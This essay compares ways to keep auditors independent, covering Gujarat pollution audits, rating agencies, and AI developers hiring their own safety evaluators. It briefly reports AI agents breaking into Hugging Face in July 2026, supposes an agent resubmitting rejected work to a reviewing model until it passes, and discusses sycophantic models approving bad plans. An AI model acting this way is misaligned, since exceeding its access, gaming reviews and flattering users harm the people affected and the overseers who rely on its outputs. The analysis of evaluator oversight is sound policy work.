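A client that must rotate its auditor, or hire two at once, still picks the firms and pays them. Other remedies take away the client's choice, its control of the fee, or both. Regulators have seldom tried them in finance, and the strongest evidence comes from a test on factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of the factories in the later test hired and paid a private audit firm. Its staff visited in three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the court's safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, auditors who filed false reports could lose theirs, and no firm could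 audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The safeguards did not work. Regulators, auditors and factory managers all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000. Auditors could hardly have taken all the samples for that fee. The three-year limit was much shorter than Europe's ten-year limit, but an auditor known for leniency could expect work from other plants when its term at one ended.

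Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and chose 233 at random for the new system. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

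- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

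Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

### What changed

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For suspended particles in chimney gas, 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, and the engineers reported 59 percent.

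The pattern was similar across all eight pollutants in the comparison:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84% | 67% |
| According to the repeat reading | 56% | 62% |
| Excess reported by the auditor | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance, but auditors under it still placed 39 percent of their particle readings in the narrow band below the limit. The engineers found 14 percent there.

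Plants under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions again about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants, and nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which remained over it. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

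About 30 percent of plants filed no audit report in a given year under either system, and dirty plants seem to have been the most likely not to file. Assigning auditors does not stop a client from skipping the audit.

### Which part did the work

The sample was too small for the researchers to test each part separately, so the experiment cannot show what random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and invent the readings. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when the auditor's work is checked. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling will probably not take the samples.

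Their figures show that higher pay cannot explain the result. The new fee averaged 21,000 rupees more than the old price, but doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more. Even in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, less than they could save by inventing readings. Auditors presumably also feared exclusion from the scheme or loss of their certificates, or were willing to be honest once no client would punish them for it.

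Better auditors do not explain the difference either. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These 15 firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them directly.

The researchers have weaker evidence on two parts of the new system, the pay for accuracy and the checks. When pay for accuracy began at the start of 2010, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers did not randomise that timing, so something else could have caused the jump. Reports had already been higher in 2009, so assignment, the flat fee and the checks had some effect without pay for accuracy. The checks may also work without assignment. Auditors whose readings the engineers had recently repeated became more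 accurate even at plants that still hired and paid them, apparently because they realised that their readings could be checked there too.

There is some evidence for checking and for pay separately, but none for assignment alone. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, tentatively, the benefit at about $7,300. They also warn that the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

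Pollution is unusually easy to check, because anyone with the right equipment can sample the same chimney ten days later. A second accountant can go through the same books, but at much greater expense, and may honestly disagree about an estimate. A AAA rating is even harder to check, because an error may not show for years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for auditors who need time to learn a client's business.

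### Auditors by lot in Italian towns

As far as Duflo and colleagues knew in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly in every audit market. By then, Italy had partly moved away from that model for its towns, and South Korea had done so for some of its companies.

Italian municipalities must have outside auditors, and until 2011 the town's own politicians chose them. A law passed that year replaced this with a lottery, in which the Interior Ministry's local offices draw names from a regional list of qualified accountants. The town still pays the auditor. Auditors serve three-year terms, and each town joined the lottery when its current auditor's term ended, so towns switched in different years for reasons unrelated to their finances.

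The economist Silvia Vannutelli used this staggered timing in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* to compare towns already in the lottery with towns that still had their old auditors. After the switch, towns increased their budget surpluses by about 9 percent and debt repayments by about 8 percent. As in Gujarat, the clients' behaviour changed as well as the reports.

The Italian evidence isolates the effect of assignment better than the Gujarat experiment does, because the Italian reform did not also introduce a flat fee from a common pool, repeat audits or pay for accuracy. But a town that joined the lottery usually got a new auditor, so part of the effect may come from ending a familiar relationship. One would expect larger surpluses if auditors had become less tolerant of optimistic budgets, but larger surpluses do not prove that the accounts were better.

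Parliament partly reversed the reform in 2019. Larger towns have a board of three auditors, and their councils may again choose the chair, who leads the audit, while the lottery fills the other two seats.

### Designated auditors in South Korea

South Korean regulators have long been able to assign an auditor to a company that worries them, such as one in financial trouble or caught breaking accounting rules. The accounting researchers Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi compared companies that were assigned an auditor in the 1990s with companies that chose their own. Those with assigned auditors had smaller unexplained accruals, which suggests less manipulation of profits. However, the regulator had singled these companies out, and their managers may have behaved better because they knew they were being watched, whoever audited them.

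After an accounting scandal at the shipbuilder Daewoo, a 2017 law extended designation to ordinary listed companies. Each company may choose its auditor freely for six years, and then the regulator names one for the next three. The regulator first named auditors under this rule for the 2020 financial year. This is a kind of rotation in which the company cannot use the compulsory change to find a more lenient firm.

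As under other forms of rotation, the outgoing auditor may be stricter because another firm will soon see the accounts. The designated firm cannot lose the client for three years and will probably lose it afterwards whatever it does, so it has little to gain from being lenient or efficient. Companies have complained of much higher fees and of auditors who did not know their industry. The law also set minimum audit hours, which would have raised fees even without designation, so the effects of the two rules on fees are hard to separate.

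In Korea, unlike in Gujarat, the company pays the designated auditor directly and negotiates the fee with it. The auditor knows the company cannot walk away, so it can push for a higher fee. Setting the fee in advance would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide what an audit of each company should cost.

The government has since loosened the rule. In 2023 it kept the cycle of six years with a chosen auditor and three with a designated one, but narrowed the other grounds for designation. In 2024 it announced that companies with especially good audit governance could put off their designated period by three years. The exemption gives companies a reason to strengthen their audit committees, but it also lets a company go on choosing its own auditor because its oversight appears independent.

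### The Franken amendment

In May 2010 the U.S. Senate passed a financial reform bill that included Senator Al Franken's proposal to stop issuers of structured securities from choosing their own raters. A new Credit Rating Agency Board, under the SEC, would have chosen the raters instead. Investors would have held most of the board's seats, with at least one each for issuers, rating agencies and independent members.

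An issuer would have sent its deal to the board, which would then have picked one of the agencies it considered qualified, perhaps by lottery or in rotation. The board could give more deals to agencies with good records, but it could not ask for or consider the issuer's preference. An agency could turn a deal down if it explained why in writing.

The issuer would still have paid the agency, but it could no longer have threatened to take its next assigned rating elsewhere.

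The bill would have let issuers buy further ratings from agencies of their choice, but would have required them to disclose publicly which rating came from the assigned agency. Suppose the issuer buys one more rating, both agencies make honest one-notch errors, as in the earlier examples, and the issuer publishes the second rating only if it is higher. An investor who averages the published ratings will be about 0.28 of a notch too optimistic, half the bias from seeing only the better of two ratings. An investor who looks only at the assigned rating faces no selection bias.

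The final Dodd-Frank Act did not include the board. Section 939F instead gave the SEC two years to study the idea and then told it to create an assignment system by rule "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", wording that allowed it to do nothing. If the SEC did act, it had to adopt the Senate's version unless it judged that another system would serve the public better.

### The objections

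The SEC presented the difficulties of assigned credit ratings as open questions in its *Solicitation of Comment To Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), published in the Federal Register.

An agency that is sure of a share of the deals has less reason to compete on accuracy. If the SEC or the board set the fee too low, agencies might put less work into each rating, and if agencies set it themselves, they might overcharge issuers who could not refuse them. One possible answer was to pay half the fee at the start and the rest over the life of the security, withholding any unpaid portion if the security defaulted.

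Withholding fees would probably be too weak an incentive. Suppose an agency charges $500,000 and the board withholds half. If a lenient rating raises the chance of default from 1 percent to 5 percent, the agency's average loss rises by at most $10,000, or 2 percent of its fee. Investors in a deal with hundreds of millions of dollars of AAA debt would lose far more.

The bill's stronger incentive was the power to send fewer deals to agencies with poor records. That would have taken a long time to work, because few securities rated as safe default in good years. Assigning agencies by lottery would also have done little about their shared error over housing, since most of them would have given the same AAA rating. But an assigned agency would have had less reason to rate a deal higher than its own model supported, which is where Griffin and colleagues found signs of catering.

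Another objection was that investors might read assignment as a "stamp of approval" and do less analysis of their own, when other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act were meant to reduce reliance on ratings. The Senate bill required every assigned rating to carry a statement that no federal agency had evaluated, approved or certified it. Investors might not have given this statement much weight, since an official board would have judged the rating agency qualified and reviewed its work every year.

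The SEC also asked whether agencies, no longer catering to issuers, would cater to the board instead. An agency that depends on the board for work might give the ratings the board seemed to favour, and politicians might put pressure on the board. For instance, a government that wanted cheaper mortgages would have an interest in generous ratings of mortgage securities. A lottery reduces this danger because nobody decides who gets the next deal, but a pure lottery cannot reward accuracy.

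There were also doubts about capacity. Eight agencies were registered to rate asset-backed securities in 2011, and the three largest had produced about 94 percent of the outstanding ratings of structured products. A lottery with equal chances would have sent five-eighths of new deals to the five agencies that together had produced 6 percent of the ratings. Weighting the draw by capacity would have avoided the overload but left the three largest dominant.

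The Reason Foundation's *Letter to SEC Regarding Assigned Ratings* called the idea "well-intentioned" but highly vulnerable to unintended consequences. An older legal limit also complicates any system that rewards accuracy. Kane (2020), then head of the SEC's credit ratings office, pointed out in a speech that the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The Senate bill would have explicitly tasked its board with judging how well agencies' methods worked.

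### A study and a roundtable

The SEC's staff received 32 comment letters, six from recognised rating agencies, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) appeared that December, with a cover note that the Commission had expressed no view on the analysis. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff weighed three options: an assignment system, changes to the rule that opens a deal's data to competing agencies, and other ways of paying agencies. The staff did not choose among them and suggested a roundtable as the next step. Griffin and colleagues noted a few months later that some observers already expected little reform.

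The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* on May 14, 2013, with one panel on each of the three courses. In August 2014 it adopted its main package of new rules for rating agencies, which did not include an assignment system. Congress had left the decision to the SEC, which could refuse simply by not acting. The SEC had a list of serious objections and no trial like the one in Gujarat to weigh against them. It also had little reason to hurry, since issuers were selling far fewer structured securities than before the crisis.

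### Modellers in place of raters

By 2009 the rating agencies had downgraded so many mortgage securities that US insurers faced large increases in the capital they had to hold. The NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, stopped using agency ratings for these securities. It hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on residential mortgage securities, and a year later it hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial ones. The issuers had no say in the choice and did not pay either firm.

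The NAIC also changed how the opinion affected a bond's risk class. Previously, the rating set the class regardless of what the insurer had paid for the bond or written it down to. Under the new system, the class depended on how the modeller's expected value for the bond compared with its value in the insurer's accounts.

Suppose a bond has a face value of $100, the modeller expects it to repay $60, and the insurer has already written it down to $58. The bond counts as very safe because the insurer should recover more than its accounts show, so the insurer needs to hold almost no capital against it. A rating agency would give the same bond a very low grade because investors are expected to lose $40 of the original $100, and under the old rules the insurer would have had to hold a large amount of capital.

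A good argument for the change is that charging capital against a loss the insurer has already recorded counts the loss twice. But capital is also meant to absorb larger-than-expected losses. If the bond in the example repays only $45, the insurer loses another $13 and has set aside almost no capital to cover it.

The economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp estimated that insurers needed less than $4 billion of capital against these securities in 2012, compared with about $19 billion under the old system. In later work with Farzad Saidi, they found that insurers became more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded bonds.

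None of this implies that PIMCO or BlackRock skewed its estimates. The capital requirement fell because regulators chose a lenient formula when their insurers were short of capital. A regulator that hires the expert still decides what to ask and how to use the answer, and its industry can pressure it on both.

### When investors pay

The other way to break the link between rater and issuer is to go back to charging the people who use the ratings. The change in the 1970s gives a rare chance to watch the same agencies under both models. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P went on charging investors until 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*

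While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were on average higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was mainly in bonds that were of lower quality or from which S&P could expect larger fees, as the theory of catering predicts. The economy was in recession when S&P switched, but a recession should have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bond. The comparison cannot show which agency was right, and S&P may partly have been correcting ratings that were too harsh.

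More recent studies compare the large agencies with small ones that investors pay. The best known of the small agencies, Egan-Jones, sold its ratings to subscribers long before it built its business in private ratings for insurers. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that an issuer-paid agency rated companies more favourably than an investor-paid one, and that the gap was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In research reviewed by Griffin and colleagues, Cornaggia and Cornaggia found issuer-paid ratings less accurate and slower to change, and Bruno and co-authors judged Egan-Jones's ratings superior.

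Some of this advantage may reflect what each agency's customers want. Subscribers who trade bonds want early warning and will accept some false alarms. Issuers, and investors whose rules force them to sell after a downgrade, prefer stable ratings. An agency that reacts quickly will tend to look better in tests of timeliness, even if nobody has pressed its competitor to be lenient. These different preferences would not explain why the gap grows with the amount of business at stake.

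Griffin and colleagues also cite Xia's finding that S&P's ratings of companies improved in quality in response to competition from Egan-Jones, especially for companies that outsiders find hard to assess. Becker and Milbourn found the opposite when the competitor was Fitch. The difference makes sense if competition pushes agencies toward what the competitor's customers want. Issuers paid Fitch, so S&P could lose business to it by being too strict, whereas investors paid Egan-Jones, whose ratings could show that S&P's were too lenient.

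### Free riding, and investors who want a high grade

Investor-paid agencies have stayed small for much the same reason that the large agencies gave up the model, which is that investors can benefit from ratings without paying for them. Skreta and Veldkamp show that payment by investors would reduce the selection bias but could make the market for ratings collapse. In their model, investors who have paid for a good rating bid more for the bond, and everyone else can see the price rise. Suppose a rating costs $500,000 to produce and 50 investors would use it, at $10,000 each. If 40 of them rely on the bond's price instead, the other ten must pay $50,000 each, and some of those will drop out too. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that even biased ratings may be better than none.

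A levy on all investors, or on all trades in a bond, would solve the free-rider problem. But someone would have to decide which agencies received the money, which would raise the same questions the SEC asked about the assignment board.

Investors may not want accurate ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp allowed for this by assuming that some investors could buy only highly rated securities, so an inflated rating would give them more to choose from. They still expected no shopping, because investors in their model use all available information when bidding. But an investor can know that a rating is inflated and still want it to show its regulator. US life insurers seem to do this with private ratings.

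The Franken board would have been open to the same problem. Investors were to hold a majority of its seats, and it had to consider formal feedback from institutional investors when it chose a method of assigning deals. A pension fund that bears its own losses would have reported lenient agencies, but an insurer would have had a reason to praise them if their generous ratings let it hold less capital.

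## AI developers who hire their own safety evaluators

Developers of the most capable AI systems often bring in third-party evaluators, including nonprofits, research groups and consulting firms, to judge how safe those systems are. The evaluators test whether a model could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon, whether it lies or does things nobody assigned it, and whether the developer's safeguards work. A developer may respond to bad results by adding safeguards or postponing a release. Developers often summarise the results in a "system card", the report they publish with a new model.

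An AI developer normally chooses its safety evaluator and often pays it, as a bond issuer does with a rating agency. The developer also decides how much time the evaluator gets with the model and which documents and employees it can consult.

### The arrangements in late 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, has said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access.

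Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Under the deal, described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's staff will test models, observe their training and talk directly to employees. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic will add other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers.

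On September 29, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Each company is to have technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. In the US, a company's audit committee must appoint and pay its financial auditor, but Business Standard does not list choosing the evaluator among the duties of the accord's board committee.

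Avani Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

Several American laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes two of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets its consumer-protection department approve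 up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability.

Weil also wrote, incorrectly, that California's bill on verification organisations, SB 813, had failed. The governor approved it on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the official text and log of actions reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

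The law is weaker than the version Weil described, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. It gives a state agency until 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. CIO Dive reported that the governor also signed a bill that sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

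### Choosing the evaluator

A developer that can approach several verifiers and show only the favourable result gains as much from shopping around as an audit client or a bond issuer does. If each honest verifier passed an unsound case 20 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, a developer that tried all five verifiers in a scheme the size of Connecticut's would have a 67 percent chance of at least one pass. The chance would be lower if the verifiers used similar tests.

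Weil argues that developers will shop in this way because bond issuers did. He gives no example of a developer that left a strict evaluator for a lenient one, so his argument rests on the analogy. Researchers can see when a company changes auditors, but checking whether AI developers shop for evaluators would be difficult. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

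AI developers could be required to name every evaluator they approached or dropped, much as US public companies must report a change of auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Having a regulator or a lottery assign evaluators would remove the developer's choice, but the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs), told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of them specialise in one kind of risk, so a lottery might have few qualified evaluators to draw from.

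Anthropic plans to use several evaluators at once, which would help if all of them could publish. If Anthropic could choose which of their reports to release, having more evaluators would make it easier to pick a favorable one.

### Paying the evaluator

California's law lets an independent verification organization (IVO) accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses but bars any payment that depends on the result. The IVO still wants the company to hire it again, as rating agencies did after their 2008 agreement with New York, and that is enough to make evaluators cater to their clients.

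Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although Anthropic says pooled or government money should eventually fund such work. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In 2025 they agreed to deploy AI at client companies together and to form a group of 30,000 people trained on Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in the coming year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

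A damaging report on Claude could cost Accenture more than the evaluation contract, because it also earns money by helping clients use Claude. But a scandal would hurt Accenture's large business elsewhere, which gives it a reason to be strict under DeAngelo's theory of auditors. Arthur Andersen also had a large business to lose. According to Tech Policy Press, it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but AI evaluators face no such general ban.

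On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers wrote in a published letter that embedded evaluators, to be independent, should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture's work on Claude appears to break the condition about other business.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it does receive free computing power and access to unreleased models. It has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* adds that METR shares a research centre with some of the developers' staff. METR also investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents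 broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to a researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says the researcher joined the board after the investigation ended.

Paying evaluators from a pooled fund, as in the Gujarat pollution audits, would stop their fees from depending on their findings, but a developer that still chose its evaluator could pick a lenient one.

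### Letting the evaluator in

An otherwise independent evaluator can still be ineffective if it gets too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

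Audit clients have a stronger reason to cooperate than AI developers do, because an auditor who is denied records can withhold the clean opinion the client needs. SecureBio could disclose how little time it had to test OpenAI's model, but OpenAI did not need SecureBio's approval to release it.

Even a government evaluator could have this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate a model before its release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. A developer might also benefit from giving CAISI access slowly.

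Embedding evaluators in the company should solve some of these problems, since they would see models long before release. But they may become too familiar with the staff, a risk that European audit rules address by rotating partners. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to speak to people as well as read documents, but that those who share an office and a social life with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consulting firm, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the embedded evaluators would be an obvious remedy, though some knowledge of the company would be lost.

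Anthropic also reserves the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports. Amodei has said that the company could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. But a serious weakness in a model's safeguards may well be security-sensitive, so the promise means little unless someone other than Anthropic judges disputed redactions.

A second evaluator can in principle repeat the first one's tests, as engineers did in Gujarat, because a model can be run again. This is less reliable than sampling the same chimney again. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that models behaved somewhat differently depending on who the user appeared to be, although the effects were small on average. Two honest evaluators could therefore get different results.

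### Who should judge the developers

The law professor Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators, whom AI developers must pay for oversight. Her co-author on *Regulatory Markets* was affiliated with Anthropic. The policy analyst Dean Ball favours a voluntary version that would protect participating developers from some lawsuits. Fathom turned his idea into model legislation and was the source of the California bill SB 813, according to the state Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom says it accepts no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

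Supporters of licensed verifiers mainly argue that officials know less about AI than developers do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say competing specialists could maintain better standards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the advantage is that one organisation builds the system, another tests it and a third sets the standard. The government can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient.

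Weil replies that governments use verifiers because they lack technical expertise, and that they would need the same expertise to spot lenient ones. This seems too strong. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings, so a small expert body might be able to police a much larger market. It would still need enough expertise to challenge the verifiers' technical judgement.

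Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US auditors. It would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a certification scheme for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the funders of the institute Brundage leads include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and employees of AI developers.

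The American precedent for a body that oversees auditors is mixed. Opinion shopping fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the decline seems to have been temporary.

Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would have to pay the claims. He points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they lost money when electrical faults burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but their customers demand honest tests because a faulty product would usually hurt them. AI customers may have less reason to do so, since much of the harm from AI could fall on people who never bought it.

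A developer could still shop for the cheapest policy. Suppose two insurers make honest estimates of the developer's expected claims, each with a standard deviation of $10 million. The lower estimate will be about $5.6 million too low on average, the same bias as in the choice between two ratings. But the insurer that wins the business loses that money, so unlike a rating agency, it has a reason to correct for the bias.

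Insurance works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, so the premium would reflect about 1 percent of the risk. Weil accepts that insurers have no more at stake here than paid auditors. He would add public oversight, make insurers liable for false risk assessments, and possibly have all the leading developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment during tests, would reduce the larger risks too.

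Insurers may also be unable to do the job yet. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are withdrawing from AI partly because they can't see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. Weil expects insurers to reward openness with lower premiums, but they would still need evaluators with good access. Insurance would therefore change who evaluators answer to, not replace them.

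Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), argue that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They suggest that private auditors under public oversight could handle a company's governance and security, and tests that need only the model's outputs. They studied nine American and European auditing systems, including those for aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity, and found that public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were greater. Drawing on earlier auditing research, their framework describes auditors chosen by the client as "lenient for re-selection". They note that their study does not measure how well the systems work.

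A public evaluator would be expensive, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a government evaluator could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing, because there are only about five leading developers. According to Curi, however, the White House preferred in September 2026 to let the industry police itself. A public evaluator would also need protection from political pressure, which helped shape the lenient capital formula that US insurance regulators adopted for mortgage securities after 2009.

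## Choosing the AI advisor that agrees

AI advisors, meaning AI systems that people consult for a judgement and then act on, are unusually easy to shop for. A company that wants another credit rating or a new auditor has to pay and wait, whereas someone who dislikes an AI system's advice can open a different system, reword the question or ask again, usually within a minute and for almost nothing. Choosing among the answers can bias the result even if every answer is honest. Developers may also train a system in ways that make it agree too readily, which has much the same effect as catering.

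### Seven tries at a bad plan

Suppose a manager wants to move a company's customer records to a new system over a weekend without making a backup. The plan is bad, and each AI advisor approves plans this bad 10 percent of the time. If the manager asks seven advisors and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52 percent. With 22 advisors, it is 90 percent.

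Repeated tries make an approval less informative, as they do with audit opinions, so colleagues who see only the approval will overrate it. If the same advisors approve 80 percent of good plans, an approval from a single consultation is eight times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one. If the manager was willing to ask up to seven times, an approval is only about twice as likely for a good plan.

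The manager can shop for agreement with one system instead of seven. AI models' word choice is usually partly random, so asking again can bring a different answer. Rewording the question can also change the answer. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions research, not yet peer-reviewed, in which changes to pronouns or tone flipped models' moral judgements of the same conflict.

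In principle, software could shop for opinions without anyone intending it. If a company lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) resubmit rejected work to a reviewing model until the work passes, the same arithmetic applies, and the agent may try far more than seven times.

People also have honest reasons to ask several systems. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users checked its answers against other models, web searches or books. One proposed weak business ideas on purpose and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Other users, especially people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation, wanted a system that would affirm them. The researchers collected posts by searching for words connected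 with flattery, so the study can't be used to estimate how common either habit is. But because some users consult other sources to check answers, switching between advisors is weak evidence of opinion shopping. It matters more whether the user takes the unwelcome answers into account.

### How often models make the same mistake

The 52 percent figure assumes that the advisors' mistakes are independent. If half of the wrong approvals instead come from flaws that every model misses, 5 percent of bad plans get approval from every model. With the other mistakes still independent, the chance of at least one approval in seven tries falls to about 35 percent. If the models shared all their mistakes, the chance would be 10 percent, and asking more than one model would not increase it.

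Shared mistakes also make honest second opinions less useful. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of all seven advisors approving a bad plan would be one in ten million. With the shared flaws in the example, it is 5 percent, so a careful manager who asked all seven could be badly misled by their agreement.

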